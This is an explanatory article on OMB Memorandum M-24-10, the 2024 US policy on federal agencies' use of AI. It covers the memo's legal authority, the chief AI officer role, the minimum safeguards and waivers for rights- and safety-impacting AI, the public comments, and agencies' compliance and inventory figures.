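# OMB Memorandum M-24-10 on Federal Agencies' Use of Artificial Intelligence

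## What was M-24-10, and whom did it put in charge of AI?

M-24-10 was a memorandum on how United States government agencies could use artificial intelligence (AI). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for the executive branch, issued it on 28 March 2024 under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, signed it and addressed it to the heads of executive departments and agencies. Every agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, and most had to publish a yearly list of their AI uses. Where AI could seriously affect people's rights or safety, the agency had to apply minimum safeguards or stop using it. On 3 April 2025, under President Trump, OMB rescinded the memo and replaced it with M-25-21, which kept much of its structure.

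### Why the memo bound agencies but gave the public no rights

OMB has separate arms for the budget, management and reviewing legislation, according to *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, a history of the memo by the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and the law professor Andrew Selbst (2025). The management arm regularly sends agencies memos on how to buy and run technology. Its Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer led the work on M-24-10.

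Agencies must follow such a memo. One commenter on the draft doubted that OMB could lawfully order an agency to switch off a non-compliant system. In its response to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB answered that two recent statutes on AI in government supported the order, adding to a much older power to set binding policy on the government's information technology. Young also wrote that if a court blocked one provision, OMB meant the rest to stay in force.

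M-24-10 was binding, but OMB did not commit in advance to withholding budget approval from agencies that failed to comply. Some commenters had asked for this penalty. OMB said that it had other ways to oversee agencies and that the statutes and orders behind the memo did not specify this one. Pressure to comply therefore had to come from within the executive branch, through agencies' reports to OMB and OMB's response to them, and from the publicity created by the memo's disclosure rules.

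People affected by an agency's AI could not enforce M-24-10 themselves. Young wrote that the memo governed only agencies' own use of AI and created no rights or obligations for the public. If an agency had denied a veteran's claim with the help of an AI tool that lacked the required safeguards, the veteran could not have sued under the memo. A lawsuit would have needed another basis, such as the Constitution's guarantee of due process or the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. Those protections stayed the same because OMB meant its safeguards to supplement existing law.

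### The statutes and orders behind it

The line of authority starts with *Executive Order 13960*, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2020. The order set out nine principles for the government's use of AI, including that AI should be lawful, accurate, understandable and regularly monitored, and that its benefits should significantly outweigh its risks. It also started the yearly inventories of AI uses, had each agency name an official to coordinate the work, and gave OMB 180 days to publish a plan for policy guidance on putting the principles into practice.

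The AI in Government Act of 2020, which became law the same month, on 27 December, required OMB's director to send a memorandum on AI to the head of each agency within 270 days. The U.S. Code's *Guidance for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* records this requirement. The deadline fell in late September 2021, and OMB missed it by two and a half years.

In December 2022, when OMB had still not issued the memo, Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act. Friedler and Selbst read the act as essentially a repeat of the earlier instruction, but it also added requirements. The text, which appears under *Public Buildings, Property, and Works* in the U.S. Code, requires OMB to take account of the 2020 order's principles and makes the inventories a statutory requirement for five years. It also requires OMB to address any other concern that its director considers relevant to the appropriate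 use and protection of government data. OMB later relied on this rather open-ended clause to defend its power to stop non-compliant AI.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 supplied the detail. The order covered AI policy in general, but one section amounts to an outline of M-24-10 (Federal Register, 2023): a chief AI officer in each agency, governance boards and AI strategies at the larger agencies, minimum safeguards for AI that affects rights or safety, and a list of uses that agencies must presume to have such effects. Biden gave OMB 150 days to issue the memo, and OMB issued it on the last day. OMB had published a 26-page draft only two days after the order, so Friedler and Selbst conclude that the drafting was already well under way.

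President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 when he returned to office in 2025, but the two statutes still required OMB to have some kind of guidance. Neither he nor President Biden rescinded the 2020 order.

### What the memo took from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Biden told OMB to draw the safeguards, where appropriate, from two existing documents. One was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. Its five principles were safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The other document was the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

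Friedler and Selbst argue that the memo owes far more to the Blueprint than to NIST's framework. NIST lets each organisation decide which risks it cares about and how much risk it will accept, so an organisation that tolerates high risk can follow the framework and do very little. The Blueprint and the memo both name the harms in advance and group them under the same headings (civil rights and liberties, equal opportunities, access to essential services), in nearly the same words. Both also call for tests to show that a system will work in its real-world context, and provide for a "fallback and escalation system" for people who want to contest a result.

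OMB did not copy everything in the Blueprint. The Blueprint was meant for any automated system with the potential to meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access. OMB's extra rules for rights set a higher bar, applying only where the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action. OMB also left out most of the Blueprint's privacy principle. Friedler and Selbst report, on what they call anecdotal evidence, that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already covered privacy. They add that a different office within OMB handles the subject.

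Friedler has a stake in this account because she helped write the Blueprint while working at the White House science office and also contributed to M-24-10. Her involvement hardly matters for the borrowed phrases, since anyone can compare the two texts, but the explanation of why privacy was dropped is harder to check.

### Which agencies and which AI

M-24-10 covered more agencies than the executive orders had. Both orders excluded independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, but Young included them by adopting the wider definition of "agency" used in the two statutes. The memo did not cover the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), the Federal Election Commission, or laboratories that contractors run for the government. It also did not cover state and local governments, even when they spend federal money.

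OMB took its definition of AI from the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, because the AI in Government Act refers to that definition. It consists of five overlapping descriptions and is broad enough to include systems that learn from data, systems that act without much human oversight, and techniques meant to approximate a cognitive task. Young added notes on how to read the definition, the most consequential being that "no system should be considered too simple" to count as AI, regardless of the model's size or the amount of data used to train it.

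Friedler and Selbst give the example of the Care Assessment Needs score, which the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to sort patients by risk. The score is calculated with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted set of facts about a person into a probability. Few people would now think of that as AI, but the score counted as AI under M-24-10, and it can affect a veteran's health care.

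The definition of AI excluded systems whose behaviour came only from rules that people had written. A benefits formula based only on such rules was therefore not AI, even if it greatly affected the applicant. Some commenters asked OMB to add automated decision systems as a category, but OMB refused because such systems do not always use AI.

Several activities were also out of scope:

- writing regulations or policy about other people's use of AI;
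- examining an AI product because its provider is the target, or possible target, of an enforcement or national security action;
- developing general tests and standards for AI;
- basic and applied research, unless its purpose was to build a particular AI application for the agency.

The memo's enforcement exclusion applied when an agency examined an AI product to see whether it broke the law, but not when the agency used the same product to investigate someone else.

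The largest gap in M-24-10's coverage was AI used as a component of a national security system, a legally defined class that includes systems for intelligence and military command. OMB said it had no choice because Executive Order 14110 reserved those systems for a separate presidential memorandum. Some commenters feared that agencies would stretch the label to shield law enforcement or immigration tools. OMB replied that federal law limits the grounds for using it.

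The intelligence agencies and the Defense Department had different partial exemptions. Intelligence agencies did not have to apply the minimum safeguards or publish inventories, but they did have to name a chief AI officer. The Defense Department had to apply the safeguards to AI outside national security systems, but it only had to publish aggregate figures on its AI uses rather than list each one.

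### The chief AI officer

Each agency head had 60 days to name a chief AI officer, a deadline the law firm Benesch calculated as 27 May 2024. An agency that already had one had to consider whether to give that officer more authority or appoint someone else. If the officer left or was replaced, the agency had 30 days to tell OMB.

Young listed 21 responsibilities under three headings:

- **Coordination (ten).** The officer was the senior adviser on AI to the agency's head, kept the inventory, and wrote the compliance plan and the AI strategy. Other duties included advising on budgets and hiring, representing the agency on an interagency council that OMB's director chaired, and bringing diverse perspectives into decisions.
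- **Innovation (four).** The officer was to find worthwhile uses for AI, clear away obstacles to them, see that the agency shared its code and data, and speak up for AI's benefits both inside the agency and in public.
- **Risk (seven).** The officer ran the agency's programme for identifying and managing AI risks, carried out risk assessments where necessary and oversaw compliance. This heading also included the power to waive particular safeguards for particular uses, and the job of setting up controls so that non-compliant AI did not stay in service.

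About half of these duties consisted of advising, supporting or working with other officials, such as the chief financial officer on money, the personnel chief on staff and the chief information officer on code. Those officials kept all their existing powers. The chief AI officer's own authority lay mostly under the third heading, especially in deciding when to waive a safeguard.

The list also made one person responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing it. An officer who had spent the spring urging a bureau to adopt a tool might have to order the same bureau to switch it off in December. Biden's order had already assigned innovation and risk management to the same official. Combining the roles has some advantages. Someone who answers for both has a reason to find uses of AI that will pass the tests, and a separate risk officer with no stake in adoption is easy to leave out of decisions.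 But it also meant that the official who could exempt a system from a safeguard was responsible for promoting AI.

The officer's influence would depend partly on rank. At CFO Act agencies, the large departments and agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act, the position had to be at the senior executive level or an equivalent. At other agencies it had to be at least GS-15, the top grade of the main civil service pay scale. In both cases the officer had to be senior enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary or an equivalent official.

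Agencies could give the job to an existing official, such as a chief information officer or chief data officer, provided that the person had "significant expertise in AI". At CFO Act agencies, AI itself, not just data or technology in general, had to be a primary part of the role. M-24-10 set no test for expertise. Some commenters had asked for specific qualifications, including a background in civil rights at agencies that do a lot of law enforcement, and others wanted officials to hold two jobs only temporarily. OMB left the choice to the agencies because they differ so much in size, budget and mission.

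### Boards, plans, inventories and strategies

Each CFO Act agency also needed an AI governance board. The deputy secretary had to chair it, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair, and Young specified that agencies should not give either role to anyone else. This gave the officer regular access to the agency's second-in-command, though the full board had to meet only twice a year. Its members had to include the officials responsible for technology, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, procurement, budget and law, among others, and people from the programmes using AI. Agencies could use an existing committee if it met these conditions.

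Three documents were to show what each agency was doing. The first was a compliance plan, due within 180 days and then every two years until 2036. The Small Business Administration had its plan, *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024), on its website by early October. An agency that neither used AI nor expected to could instead publish a statement saying so. Some commenters wanted the plans kept from the public for security reasons, but the AI in Government Act requires their publication. Others wanted each plan to name the person responsible for every step. OMB rejected that too, saying such a list would soon go out of date and add little accountability.

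Agencies kept inventories of their AI use cases before M-24-10, but the memorandum expanded what they had to report. From 2024, they had to identify which uses affected rights or safety, describe the risks, including unequal outcomes, and explain how they were managing those risks. For uses they could not list publicly, agencies still had to release totals, including how many affected rights or safety, and report whether they complied with the memorandum.

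Only CFO Act agencies had to write an AI strategy. Each strategy had to cover the agency's most important current and planned uses of AI, the state of its computing and data, its staffing needs, its risk management and its investment priorities. The strategies were due on 28 March 2025, six days before OMB withdrew the memo.

| Deadline | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2024 (60 days) | Every agency | Name a chief AI officer and notify OMB |
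| 27 May 2024 (60 days) | CFO Act agencies | Convene an AI governance board |
| 24 September 2024 (180 days), then every two years until 2036 | Every agency | Publish a compliance plan, or a statement that it neither uses nor expects to use AI within the memo's scope |
| 1 December 2024 | Every agency outside the intelligence community | Apply the minimum safeguards or stop using the AI, unless it has an extension or waiver |
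| 28 March 2025 (365 days) | CFO Act agencies | Publish an AI strategy |
| Every year | Every agency outside the intelligence community | Publish an AI inventory (aggregate figures only for the Defense Department) |

M-24-10 provided no funding for this work, so agency heads had to use their current budgets or request more money through the usual budget process.

OMB wanted agencies to use more AI as well as safer AI. To increase use, Young mostly recommended that agencies give developers enough computing power and open-source tools, make data usable and check it for bias, adapt security approvals to AI, and find safe uses for generative AI. Sharing code, however, was required, a rule OMB added after commenters pressed for openness. Agencies outside the intelligence community had to release the custom-made code of AI in active use as open-source software, including the models and their weights,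 the numerical values that a model learns in training. They could withhold code if a law or contract prevented its release, or if release would create an identifiable risk to security, privacy, public safety or the agency's own work, but they still had to share whatever parts they could, such as the data they had used to evaluate a model. A separate memo, M-24-18 of 24 September 2024, covered purchasing. Friedler and Selbst note that under this memo, any AI that agencies bought had to meet M-24-10's risk requirements if its use affected rights or safety.

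## Which AI uses needed extra safeguards, and what were they?

M-24-10 required safeguards based on how an agency used an AI system. A language model that helped staff search an internal manual would normally have needed none of them, but the same model could have needed all fifteen if officials relied on it to decide asylum claims.

Suppose an agency that pays a federal benefit used a tool, trained on past cases, to score each new claim for signs of fraud and flag those with the highest scores. An investigator then reviewed the flagged claims and refused some of them. Under M-24-10, the agency would have had to decide whether the tool was rights-impacting, apply the safeguards if it was, and stop using it if it could not apply them.

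### The two definitions and the "principal basis" test

Young defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific individual or entity. The decision also had to have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on at least one of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- equal opportunities, such as fair access to education, housing, insurance, credit or jobs;
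- access to critical government resources or services, or the ability to apply for them.

AI was safety-impacting if its output directly produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life and well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure (including voting systems), or strategic assets such as classified information. The harm did not have to fall on an identifiable person. Some AI was both safety-impacting and rights-impacting.

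M-24-10 did not define "principal basis". The phrase "a principal basis" implies that a decision can have more than one, but agencies had to decide for themselves how heavily an official must rely on an AI output for the output to count as one.

The draft that OMB (2023) released for comment set a looser test. The output only had to be "a basis" for the decision, and effects on a community counted as well as effects on an individual. Some commenters objected that the definitions would cover harmless uses. Stanford RegLab (2024), a research group, wanted OMB to distinguish AI that makes determinations from AI embedded in routine work, such as software that digitises documents or helps staff find evidence. It warned that special appeals against AI could overwhelm some services.

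Adding "principal" excluded most document scanners, but left it unclear whether other tools were covered. An official who reads an AI summary of a long medical file instead of the file itself may be relying on the summary more than on anything else. OMB seems to have thought such a tool could be covered. Its response to comments gives the example of a text summariser, which would need very different testing for veterans' benefit applications than for news articles.

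In the fraud example, the answer depends on what investigators do with the flags. If they review each claim independently and dismiss half the flags, the agency can argue that the claimant's documents, rather than the score, are the principal basis for a refusal. That argument is much weaker if a flag automatically holds up payment, because withholding payment is itself an action with a material effect.

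### The presumed uses

As a starting point for agencies, Appendix I of the memo lists 14 purposes they had to presume were safety-impacting and 14 they had to presume were rights-impacting. The presumption applied when AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity in real-world conditions.

The safety list includes driving vehicles, detecting dangerous weapons, choosing to summon first responders, and controlling the safety-critical functions of dams, power grids and nuclear reactors. The rights list includes predicting who will commit crimes, assessing the risk posed by people travelling to the United States, measuring emotions or deception, screening tenants, and hiring or dismissing staff. An entry on health care, covering uses from diagnosis to suicide risk, appears on both lists. The fraud tool is on the rights list, under "detecting fraudulent use or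 attempted use of government services".

AI can significantly influence an outcome without being a principal basis for it, so a listed use did not always meet the definition. For example, a crime forecast that maps streets where burglaries are likely can significantly influence police patrols, which makes it a presumed use. But sending a patrol car to a street is not obviously a decision about a specific individual.

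OMB revised the lists after the consultation. For each proposed addition, it considered whether a federal agency was likely to use AI that way, whether the use was concrete enough for safeguards to work, and whether the draft already covered it. Additions to the final list of rights-impacting uses included gunshot detection and copying a person's voice or likeness without express consent.

Some commenters wanted an exhaustive list of covered uses, or risk tiers like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB rejected the list because agencies have too many missions and AI changes too fast, and it rejected the tiers, calling its own approach more streamlined. Others asked for outright bans on uses such as predictive policing and emotion recognition. OMB refused, and M-24-10 banned no use of AI by name. OMB argued that the safeguards addressed the same concerns while still allowing beneficial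 uses.

Because the lists were incomplete, agencies also had to check every other current or planned use against the definitions. An agency that decided an unlisted use met neither definition selected "neither" on a multiple-choice question in the yearly inventory and did not have to send OMB a separate justification. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) gives the inventory's format.

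### How an agency could rebut the presumption

The chief AI officer could determine that a listed use did not match the definition of rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI. If the officer had determined that the fraud tool was neither, none of the fifteen safeguards would have applied to it.

Young required the officer to make the decision personally, in coordination with other relevant officials, and to document a risk assessment specific to the system and its context. The officer had to report the determination to OMB within 30 days, with its scope, justification and supporting evidence, and reassess it if the system or its setting changed significantly. From 1 December 2024 the agency also had to certify each year that its determinations were still valid and, where law and policy allowed, publish a summary of each one with the reasons for it.

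The agency told OMB what it had decided but did not need OMB's approval, and the tool was exempt unless someone persuaded the officer to reconsider. For the fraud tool, the decision would have depended on one official's view of how much investigators rely on the flags. A careful officer could have tested this by asking investigators to judge a sample of claims without seeing the scores. But M-24-10 did not specify how strong the required supporting evidence had to be, so a less careful officer could have cited the written procedure under which a human makes the final decision.

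### The nine safeguards for both categories

If the officer left the presumption in place, the agency had to complete an impact assessment, a real-world test and an independent evaluation before using the tool, or before continuing to use it after the deadline.

The impact assessment had to state the tool's purpose and expected benefit, backed by measurements or, where measurement was not feasible, by a qualitative analysis showing that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It also had to cover the risks, the people most affected, the ways the tool could fail, and the origin and quality of the data. If a vendor refused to hand over its training data, the agency could rely on a sufficiently detailed description after making a reasonable effort to get the data. Agencies weighed the benefits and risks themselves, and Young wrote that they "should not use the AI" if its benefits did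 not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

Agencies had to run the real-world test in conditions as close as possible to those in which the tool would be used. An agency without access to the code could feed the tool sample claims and study the results. The draft had asked agencies to show "to the extent practicable" that the AI would deliver its benefits and that they had sufficiently reduced its risks. The final memo dropped that qualification but did not define a passing result.

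A hypothetical example shows why the pass mark matters. A tool screens 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, so it flags 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. About 85% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to them next, and M-24-10 left that judgment to the agency.

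Someone not directly involved in developing the tool then had to review the assessment and the test results. This "independent" evaluator could still work for the agency. The chief AI officer, an AI oversight board, or an existing test office could do the review.

The other six common safeguards applied for as long as the agency used the AI:

- **Ongoing monitoring.** The agency had to watch for declining performance and for changes in the tool's effect on rights and safety. Fraudsters adapt, so a tool trained on last year's schemes may get worse without anyone altering it.
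- **Regular risk review.** At least once a year, and after any significant modification, people had to reconsider the tool's risks, its benefits and whether the agency still needed it. They also had to repeat the real-world test. The review needed oversight from an internal authority with no direct part in developing or running the tool.
- **Mitigation of new risks.** The agency had to act on new or significantly changed risks, for example by updating the model or adding human checks. If the risk exceeded "an acceptable level" and these steps did not reduce it enough, the agency had to stop using the AI as soon as practicable. Young did not say what level was acceptable.
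- **Operator training.** Investigators had to learn how to interpret the scores and how to resist automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. The agency chose how often to train them.
- **Human oversight.** The agency had to identify which decisions or actions the AI could not take without additional human oversight and accountability. It might let the tool delay a payment overnight but never refuse a claim. Where a person could not step in immediately, the agency needed a fail-safe, such as releasing the payment if nobody reviewed the flag in time.
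- **Public notice.** The agency's inventory had to describe the tool in plain language. People who dealt with the service and were likely to feel the AI's effects also had to receive reasonable and timely notice of it. The agency could withhold sensitive law enforcement information, so it could say that it scored claims for fraud without revealing what raised a score.

The draft combined monitoring and risk review in a single requirement. OMB separated them because monitoring is mainly a technical check on performance, while the yearly review is for deciding whether the agency should still be using the AI.

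### Six more safeguards for rights-impacting AI

AI that affected only safety needed nothing further. The fraud tool needed six more safeguards, two of them before use.

The agency first had to assess the tool for discrimination. It had to record any use of data about characteristics that federal law protects, such as race or age, and Young recommended checking whether other data could stand in for them. A claimant's postcode, for instance, can be a fairly good guide to race. The agency also had to check whether the tool performed significantly worse for some demographic groups. It had to reduce any disparity that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that made the government's treatment of people less equitable. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the tool for decisions. This requirement to stop did not cover bias or inequity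 that was lawful. The agency itself judged which disparities were significant and which fixes were adequate.

The agency also had to consult affected communities and, where appropriate, seek public comment. Friedler and Selbst contrast this with testing before deployment, which was strictly required. Agencies could choose among user tests, surveys, public hearings and other methods. They did not have to consult the targets of a fraud investigation, but Young suggested that talking to a representative group might be appropriate, and told agencies to consider when to ask civil society groups, academics or other experts. An agency could therefore consult a claimants' association about the fraud tool without consulting the claimants it suspected. Negative feedback did not in itself bar an agency from using a tool, but if the agency concluded that the tool would do more harm than good, it should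 not use it.

Once the tool was in service, the agency had to monitor it for new discrimination, which could arise if, for example, the mix of claimants changed. If the agency could not sufficiently correct the problem, it had to shut the AI function down safely.

If the agency refused a person's claim as a result of the tool, it had to tell them. M-24-10 gave "the denial of benefits or deeming a transaction fraudulent" as examples of adverse decisions that required notice. The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and, where applicable, information on the right to appeal. The agency could delay the notice during an active law enforcement investigation. M-24-10 created no new right to an explanation, but agencies had to honour any that already existed. The agency also had to judge whether the AI had caused the refusal. Two agencies might reasonably have disagreed about this if,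 for example, an investigator had followed up a flag and found forged documents.

Agencies also had to offer timely human consideration and a possible remedy to people who wanted to contest the AI's effects on them. They could use or expand an existing appeals process, but an agency that could not offer an appeal had to create some other form of human oversight. Young qualified only this and one other of the fifteen safeguards with the words "where practicable", and she added "if appropriate" to the remedy. OMB's draft had applied "where practicable" to the duty to notify people instead, so the final version made the notice requirement firmer and the remedy requirement weaker.

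The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) on the memo uses fraud detection as an example and mentions neither qualification. It says that with the safeguards in place, humans oversee important decisions and affected people can seek a remedy. That was the likely result at an agency with a working appeals system, but M-24-10 did not guarantee it.

The other safeguard that applied only "where practicable" was the right to opt out of the AI in favour of a human alternative. Agencies had to make the option prominent and easy to use. The White House gave the example of air travellers, who would still be able to decline facial recognition without losing their place in the queue.

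Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI they used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct a criminal investigation. In the case of fraud, for example, the people committing it would be especially likely to opt out. If an agency also used its fraud-detection scores to decide which honest-looking claims to pay first, it would lose the exception, because detecting fraud would no longer be the AI's sole use. The agency would then have to consider whether an opt-out was practicable.

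### Comply, stop, or obtain an exception

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply the safeguards to new and existing AI, or stop using it until they complied. The draft deadline was 1 August, but OMB moved it after many commenters called it too aggressive.

The order to stop applied to the AI function, not to the whole computer system around it. The benefits agency could turn off the scoring and keep processing claims. It could also keep running the tool in controlled conditions to carry out the required tests. Agencies decided for themselves how to retire existing AI without significantly disrupting essential work.

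Agencies also initially judged for themselves whether they had complied. They had to document what they had done and be ready to report it. OMB's 2024 inventory form had 13 further questions for each rights-impacting or safety-impacting use. Only two required written answers, one on the main risks and how the agency had identified them, and the other on steps against disparities between demographic groups. Agencies chose from set answers for the rest.

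An agency that could not feasibly comply in time could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year for a particular use. It had to submit the request before 15 October 2024, explain why it could not meet the deadline, describe how it was limiting the risks in the meantime, and give a plan for full compliance. OMB could not renew the extension. The agency could have requested one for the fraud tool if, for example, the vendor needed another six months to supply data for the discrimination tests.

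An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more safeguards for a particular use. The officer first had to find, in a written risk assessment specific to the system and its context, that meeting the requirement would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". For the opt-out only, the officer could also grant a waiver if a human alternative would be less fair or if offering one would impose undue hardship on the agency.

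Waivers followed the same procedure as determinations. The agency's Chief AI Officer could not delegate the decision, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days and certify it every year. The agency also had to publish a summary. OMB added the yearly certification and public summary for waivers after commenters complained that the officers had too much discretion. But a waiver had no fixed end date, so an officer who certified it every year could keep it in force for as long as the agency used the AI. The officer also decided which agency operations were critical and what counted as an unacceptable impediment to them.

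The benefits agency might have sought a waiver from public notice, arguing that any description of the tool would help organised fraudsters evade it. The officer would have had to explain why a vaguer description was not enough. The agency would have gained less from a waiver from notifying people whose claims it refused, because other laws might still have required it to notify them.

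## How was the memo received, and did agencies comply?

OMB published its draft on 1 November 2023 and took comments from 2 November to 5 December. Ten trade associations, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for more time. OMB refused, noting that some who wanted an extension had submitted detailed comments anyway. OMB received 208 written submissions.

### What commenters objected to

The Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights group, called the proposed safeguards "an encouraging framework" (LDF, 2023). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce doubted that agencies could keep publishing every AI use each year and wanted the inventories limited to high-risk uses. OMB kept the full inventories, which Congress had already required by law.

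OMB replied to the main objections in a document it released with the final memo:

| Objection | OMB's reply |
|---|---|
| Agencies could use the national security exclusion to shield policing or immigration tools | Kept the exclusion, since a separate memorandum was to set risk practices for those systems |
| OMB may lack the power to make agencies stop using AI | Kept the order, citing its statutory powers |
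| Officials should combine the chief AI officer's job with another only temporarily | Left the choice to agencies |
| Chief AI officers have too much discretion over waivers | Added yearly certification and public summaries |
| OMB should ban some uses, such as predictive policing | Refused |
| The memo should have risk tiers like those in the EU's AI Act | Refused |
| Vendors would have to disclose their training data | Accepted descriptions of the data, but kept vendors' data in the assessment |
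| The deadline of 1 August 2024 is too early | Moved it to 1 December 2024 |

OMB made its biggest concessions on timing and disclosure. After complaints about facial recognition, it also expanded the list of uses presumed to be rights-impacting. The additions were biometric identification of suspects, missing people and victims, and biometric searches in public places that compare one person with many records.

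The dispute over training data mattered most to companies selling AI to the government. Commenters said that full documentation would be infeasible for models trained on hundreds of gigabytes of data and could expose trade secrets. Some wanted agencies to be responsible only for data they had added themselves, for example by training a vendor's model further for a particular task. OMB thought a sufficiently detailed summary would protect vendors, but it would not ignore their data, because flawed training data affects how a system performs.

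Companies also wanted to prove compliance once and have every agency accept the result. One suggestion was to use FedRAMP, the government's shared security approval process for cloud services. OMB refused because the memo's tests depended on how each agency used a product, but it agreed to have the interagency council of chief AI officers share templates and test methods.

Another change limited the discrimination tests. An agency has to know who belongs to a group to find out whether a tool works worse for that group. Some commenters warned that the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs how agencies collect information from the public, would make such data hard to get. Others did not want the government to collect more of it because they feared agencies would use it for other purposes. OMB chose steps that agencies could take with data they could already readily access. A benefits agency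 with no record of its claimants' race might therefore have had little data to test with.

### Reactions to the final memo

According to Axios (2024), Vice President Kamala Harris told reporters that she and Biden wanted the policy to be "a model for global action". Civil rights groups were mostly pleased. Maya Wiley, head of The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organisations, said in *OMB Guidance Is Major Milestone in Advancing Equitable, Civil Rights Informed Future* (2024) that the memo put the principles of the AI Bill of Rights into practice, and promised to monitor how agencies carried it out. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law noted that the memo advanced core parts of a model bill it had written.

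The privacy group EPIC also saw practices it had championed in the memo, but warned in *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024) that the memo's effect would depend on the agencies. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, welcomed the requirement that agencies explain why AI suited a task better than the alternatives, and called on Congress to legislate. A Senate bill, the *PREPARED for AI Act*, partly overlapped with the memo, and its definition of "adverse incident" included AI malfunctions that led to harm to rights or safety.

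The sharpest criticism came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which praised the broad scope of the presumed uses but said that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement significantly undercut the protections. The national security exclusion was larger because it removed whole systems from the memo, while the law enforcement exceptions mostly limited what an agency had to tell people and whether people could opt out. The ACLU also objected that state agencies could misuse AI bought with federal money without breaking any of OMB's rules.

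Industry groups focused on the memo's effects on suppliers. The Security Industry Association (2024), in *What Security Companies Need to Know About the New OMB Guidance*, told its members that the minimum safeguards were a primary feature of the policy. In March 2025, as OMB prepared to revise the memo, the software trade association BSA (2025) recommended that OMB continue efforts to remove barriers to AI adoption. That month, researchers and rights groups, including the ACLU (2025), asked OMB's new director, Russell Vought, to keep the memo's transparency and safety protections.

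### Officers and plans

Agencies had a poor record of following instructions on AI. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* that only 5 of 40 agencies had published the plans that a 2019 executive order called for. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) recount in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 AI inventories it reviewed before M-24-10.

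Agencies did better under M-24-10. At least 57 had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). Wang and colleagues searched public sources up to 20 October 2024 and found named officers at 80 of 266 agencies, or 30%. That share probably understates compliance, because the researchers counted bureaus within departments separately and some agencies may have told OMB without announcing the appointment. All 24 CFO Act agencies had publicly named an officer, as had 9 of the 11 other agencies with at least 1,000 employees.

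Of the 80 chief AI officers, 71 also held another post, most often chief information officer. Some told Wang and colleagues that this was practical, given the short deadline and tight budgets, and that a small agency might not have enough AI work for a full-time official. Officers at larger agencies saw more benefit in a dedicated role. Only the Justice Department had appointed someone from outside government, a computer science professor. More than half of the officers had worked in technology outside government, but few of those had worked specifically on AI, and one interviewee thought that the officers' council knew too little about AI.

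Few chief AI officers had much money or staff. Outside the Defense Department, agencies that requested funding for the officer's operations asked for an average of $270,000. Only 20 agencies requested staff to support the officer, and none except Defense asked for more than nine full-time positions. The Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded".

By the same October date, 42 agencies had published compliance plans and 13 had stated that they did not use AI covered by the memo. All the CFO Act agencies had published plans, five of them late. Six of the other large agencies had also published plans, which brought the rate among large agencies to 86%, compared with 12% under the 2019 order. Thirty-seven of the plans named a governance body, but only 23 explained how the agency would make its inventory comprehensive, and nine described how the agency's safeguards for generative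 AI worked in practice.

Wang and colleagues measured formal compliance and said they could not assess effectiveness. Based on anonymous interviews with officers, they warned that short deadlines and a heavy focus on risk rules could produce "compliance theater", in which agencies follow procedures at the expense of real leadership. Their audit came partly from Stanford RegLab, which had already told OMB that the draft's safeguards could overburden public services. The interviews are therefore useful evidence of how some officers saw the job, but weaker evidence that the rules were excessive.

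GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was more favourable, finding that agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements it examined from Biden's order. However, GAO had chosen requirements with clear deliverables due by the end of March 2024, eight months before agencies had to apply M-24-10's safeguards.

### The 2024 inventory

OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies as of 17 December, and agencies had identified 227 of them as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both. By 23 January 2025, OMB had raised the totals to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, with 351 in the two categories, an increase of 124. The Justice Department had 124 such uses, which suggests that its entries arrived after the first count.

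| Agency | All uses | Rights- or safety-impacting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 145 | 63% |
| Justice | 240 | 124 | 52% |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 34 | 19% |
| Agency for International Development | 137 | 17 | 12% |
| Social Security Administration | 23 | 9 | 39% |
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 4 | 1% |
| Interior | 180 | 0 | 0% |
| All 41 agencies | 2,133 | 351 | 16% |

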